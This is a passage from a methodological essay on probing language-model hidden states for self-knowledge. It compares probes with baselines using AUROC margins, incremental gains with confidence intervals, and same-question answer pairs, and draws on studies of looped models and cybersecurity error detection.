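Subtracting the first AUROC from the second gives a margin of −0.10. The model's internals are still useful to someone who knows the entity's popularity, because combining the two raises the AUROC by 0.06. Accuracy doesn't change, because the internal signal makes the flag's prediction more or less certain but is never strong enough to overturn it.

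### What to hold equal

For a margin to be informative, the probe and the baseline should differ as little as possible except in their inputs. They need the same kind and number of training questions. If the observer learns from eight models' records and the target from one, the observer has an advantage unrelated to self-knowledge. Even with equal numbers of examples, a small training set can favor the probe, so it helps to repeat the comparison with more data and see whether the margin shrinks.

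The margin also depends on the classifier used for each input. An overly simple classifier misses patterns and an overly flexible one fits noise, so either can make its input look less useful than it is. Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best predictor one can find for each input, however complex. Using the same simple classifier for both inputs instead shows more about how the information is arranged in each. A study can report both comparisons, much as Ashuach and colleagues did with their linear and neural-network probes.

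Tuning is harder to check from a published paper. For every estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 networks with random settings and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. They did this for both BERT and the fixed word vectors. A researcher who spends weeks on a probe and then runs the baseline once with default settings will usually find a positive margin. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, the encoder whose AUROC dropped to 0.523 under slightly different labels was run with only one random seed, so a second run might have scored higher.

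Only the probe can be tuned by choosing a layer, as the best-of-29-layers comparison on ConfabQA showed. To correct for this, researchers can choose the layer on held-out questions, fix a depth in advance, or average over layers. Averaging can overcorrect, since it includes early layers that nobody would use in practice.

Both predictors should also use the same train-test split. Jan Kirin, who wrote the study of looped models, describes how a careless split inflated results in an earlier paper. Each source item had produced several examples, so a random split put examples from the same item in both the training and test sets. Such leaks tend to help whichever predictor memorizes better, and a probe with thousands of inputs memorizes well.

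Finally, the result can depend on the metric. In the invented example above, the internal signal's contribution shows up in AUROC but not in accuracy. On the refined HotpotQA questions, Seo and colleagues' two metrics moved in opposite directions.

### Adding hidden states to the baseline

The invented example suggests treating hidden states like a new medical marker, and adding them to the baseline instead of subtracting one score from the other. Hewitt and colleagues write the two tests side by side. If $B$ is the baseline's input, $h$ the hidden state and $\text{Perf}$ the score on test data, the usual margin is

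$$\text{Perf}(h) - \text{Perf}(B),$$

and the incremental gain is

$$\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}]).$$

The brackets denote concatenation, and $\mathbf{0}$ is a vector of zeros that replaces the hidden state. With this setup, the hidden state no longer scores lower just because it lacks information that the baseline has.

The two methods can lead to different conclusions. Subtracting the baseline made information about parts of speech seem to fade in the later layers of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The incremental test showed that only the part already available from the word itself had faded, while the part that depended on context lasted into much deeper layers.

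A gain should also be reported with a confidence interval, because adding an input will raise or lower the score a little by chance. The usual method is to draw test questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and calculate the AUROC on them with and without the hidden states. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If a model answered each question several times, each draw must keep all the answers to a question together, since they aren't independent. If the interval includes zero, it is unclear whether the hidden states improve prediction, especially when the interval also includes gains large enough to matter.

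Kirin first joined the inputs by compressing 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with a handful of simple features. The compression kept almost none of the simple features, so the combined predictor behaved like the probe alone, and the test again amounted to subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's. Compressing only the hidden states and adding the simple features afterwards fixed the problem.

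A positive gain doesn't prove that the model has privileged knowledge. Page views measure fame only roughly, and a hidden state may reflect fame more accurately. Adding the hidden state to the baseline would then improve its predictions even if the hidden state contained nothing specific to the target model.

### A detector that hardly needs the hidden states

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) applied the incremental test to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, the model reads about an attack technique or a software weakness and gives its official identifier. An answer counts as an error if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist. The other task uses multiple-choice questions.

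Li and colleagues' main baseline is not text-only, because it uses the prompt and signals from the output, including the answer, its token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers. They trained a separate predictor on each kind of information and then combined the predictors' scores. The hidden states entered as one extra score, which kept their thousands of numbers from swamping the other signals. These hidden states also come from the answer, so the results illustrate the method but don't measure what a prefill state adds.

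| Task | Model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 (0.001 to 0.003) |
| Recall | Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 (0.001 to 0.008) |
| Multiple choice | Qwen | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 (0.019 to 0.039) |
| Multiple choice | Llama | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 (0.045 to 0.075) |

For Qwen on the recall task, hidden states gave an AUROC of 0.944, but a classifier that saw only the identifiers in the answer reached 0.9826. Without that comparison, the hidden-state result would look like impressive evidence of self-knowledge. Whether an identifier exists does not depend on the model, so the identifier-only classifier could do well by memorizing which ones were real.

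The results of a further test fit this explanation. Li and colleagues divided the identifiers into five blocks and tested on one block at a time. Qwen's baseline fell to 0.809, and the gain from the hidden states rose to 0.029. Each test counted only the identifiers in its own block, which also changed the labels, so these results aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

The baseline on recall leaves almost no room for improvement, so the gains there look far smaller than those on multiple choice. Qwen's hidden states closed about 14% of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score on recall, and 16% on multiple choice. For Llama, the figures were 14% and 24%.

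Li and colleagues also deliberately weakened the baseline by removing the token probabilities and the agreement among answers. Qwen's baseline on multiple choice fell from 0.820 to 0.568, and the gain from hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257, even though the combined predictor fell to 0.825. Reporting only the gain would have made the worse detector look about nine times as informative. Adding the full explanation that Llama wrote with its answer strengthened the baseline and reduced Llama's gain from 0.060 to 0.039.

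The gain also depended on how the hidden states were read. Replacing logistic regression with a small neural network cut Qwen's gain on multiple choice from 0.029 to 0.005, with an interval that included zero. The hidden states and the baseline were the same in both cases, so researchers who had tried only the neural network might have concluded that the hidden states added nothing.

### Early signs in a looped model

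Kirin's study applies the same test to hidden states from before the model has answered. The target model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is looped, meaning that it runs its 48 layers four times for every token. In each logic puzzle, it had to decide from some facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe used the hidden states up to the 48th token of the model's reasoning, and Kirin kept only the attempts in which the model had not stated an answer by then.

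On the first set of puzzles, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758. Token confidence, which is based on the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, reached 0.515. The gap of 0.243 is large, but token confidence was hardly better than guessing, and puzzles with longer proofs are obviously harder.

Kirin therefore generated 1,164 further puzzles and gave the baseline six facts about each one, including the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. The baseline scored 0.681, the hidden states alone 0.683, and the two together 0.734. The margin is 0.002 by subtraction, but the hidden states add 0.053 in the incremental test, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

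That result is borderline. Only 59 of the 735 test answers were wrong, and the outcome depended partly on how the software happened to divide the training puzzles for tuning. Across 31 equally valid divisions, the gain ranged from 0.052 to 0.064, and the interval excluded zero in 16. Kirin calls the result unresolved. The baseline was also unusually hard to beat because one of its six facts was which option was correct, which nobody would know for a new puzzle. Kirin included this fact because the hidden states also contained it.

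In a smaller check, adding the prefill state (the hidden state at the last token of the prompt) to the facts about the puzzle raised the AUROC by only 0.026, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.058. Adding the states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning raised it by another 0.049, with an interval that excluded zero. On these puzzles, information about success seems to arise mostly after the model starts reasoning, as it did on the medical questions that Alkiek and colleagues studied.

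### Two answers to the same question

Adding features for difficulty cannot guarantee that its effect is completely removed, because the list may omit some aspect of it. Comparing a right and a wrong answer that the model gave to the same question removes the effect of difficulty, because both attempts share the question's length, its subject, the fame of its entities and every other property of the question, including those that nobody has thought of.

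Suppose that a predictor's score for answer $a$ to question $q$ has a part $u(q)$ that depends only on the question and a part $v(q, a)$ that also depends on the answer. For a right answer $a_1$ and a wrong answer $a_2$,

$$\big[u(q) + v(q, a_1)\big] - \big[u(q) + v(q, a_2)\big] = v(q, a_1) - v(q, a_2).$$

A predictor that detects only a question's difficulty gives the same score to a right and a wrong answer to that question. It therefore ranks such pairs with 50% accuracy if ties count as half.

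On the 1,164 further puzzles, Kirin had 73 test pairs of this kind, from 43 questions. The probe gave the correct answer the higher score in 74% of them (interval 64% to 83%). The baseline, which used token confidence and question features, did so in 52%. The hidden states therefore contained information other than question difficulty.

However, a word-count classifier given the prompt and the same 48 generated tokens ranked 75% of the pairs correctly. This classifier uses part of the model's response, so it is not a text-only baseline in the sense used for prefill probes. It is still the right comparison here, because a baseline should use all the text that the hidden states reflect, and that includes the 48 tokens.

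Much of the signal seems to come from how early an answer reaches its conclusion. In 78% of a larger group of 237 pairs, the conclusion came sooner in the wrong answer than in the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly and 52% of the others. It may have detected that the model was rushing, which also showed in the wording. The result hasn't carried over to other settings. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on school mathematics problems and 57% on a second version of the model, and both intervals included 50%.

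Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) based their measure of knowledge in *Inside-Out* on the same kind of comparison. For each of about 1,700 factual questions, they sampled 1,000 answers and measured how often a scoring method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. A linear probe on the hidden states for the question and answer together scored on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best method based on the model's output probabilities. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

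This is good evidence that the hidden states contain facts the model's answers don't reveal. It isn't evidence of privileged knowledge, because the comparison was with the target model's own probabilities. Another language model that has learned the same facts could also rank the true answer first.

A signal that passes the same-question test can still have more than one explanation. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, took one right and one wrong answer to each question and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. Lu then fitted a direction to the correctness labels on mathematics questions and tested it on film questions, and did the same in reverse, using as test cases only right answers the model had confidently rejected and wrong answers it had confidently endorsed. In all eight tests, covering four models, the direction tended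 to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones, which means it followed the model's opinion of an answer more closely than the truth.

This result makes the probes look worse than they are, because Lu tested only on answers for which the model's opinion was wrong. That opinion is usually a good guide to correctness, but any probe that relied on it was bound to do badly on those answers. The result does still show that the probes relied on the model's opinion. If that is most of what they detect, asking the model may work nearly as well as using a probe.

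None of this works for the prefill state. The model computes that state before it chooses the first token of its answer, so a right and a wrong answer to the same question have the same prefill vector. Every probe therefore gives both answers the same score, and the result is 50% whatever the state contains. Comparing answers to the same question also removes everything about the model that stays the same between attempts, including whether it has stored the fact, which is what a prefill probe is supposed to detect.

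Controlling for difficulty before the answer begins requires keeping the question the same and changing the model. Disagreement subsets do this with different models, but selecting questions by their outcome introduces distortions. Gottesman and Geva's fine-tuning experiment did it with two versions of one model, but it covered only 20 subjects and used the state at the subject's name. Repeating the experiment with the prefill states of many ordinary questions would provide the comparison that sampled answers cannot provide.
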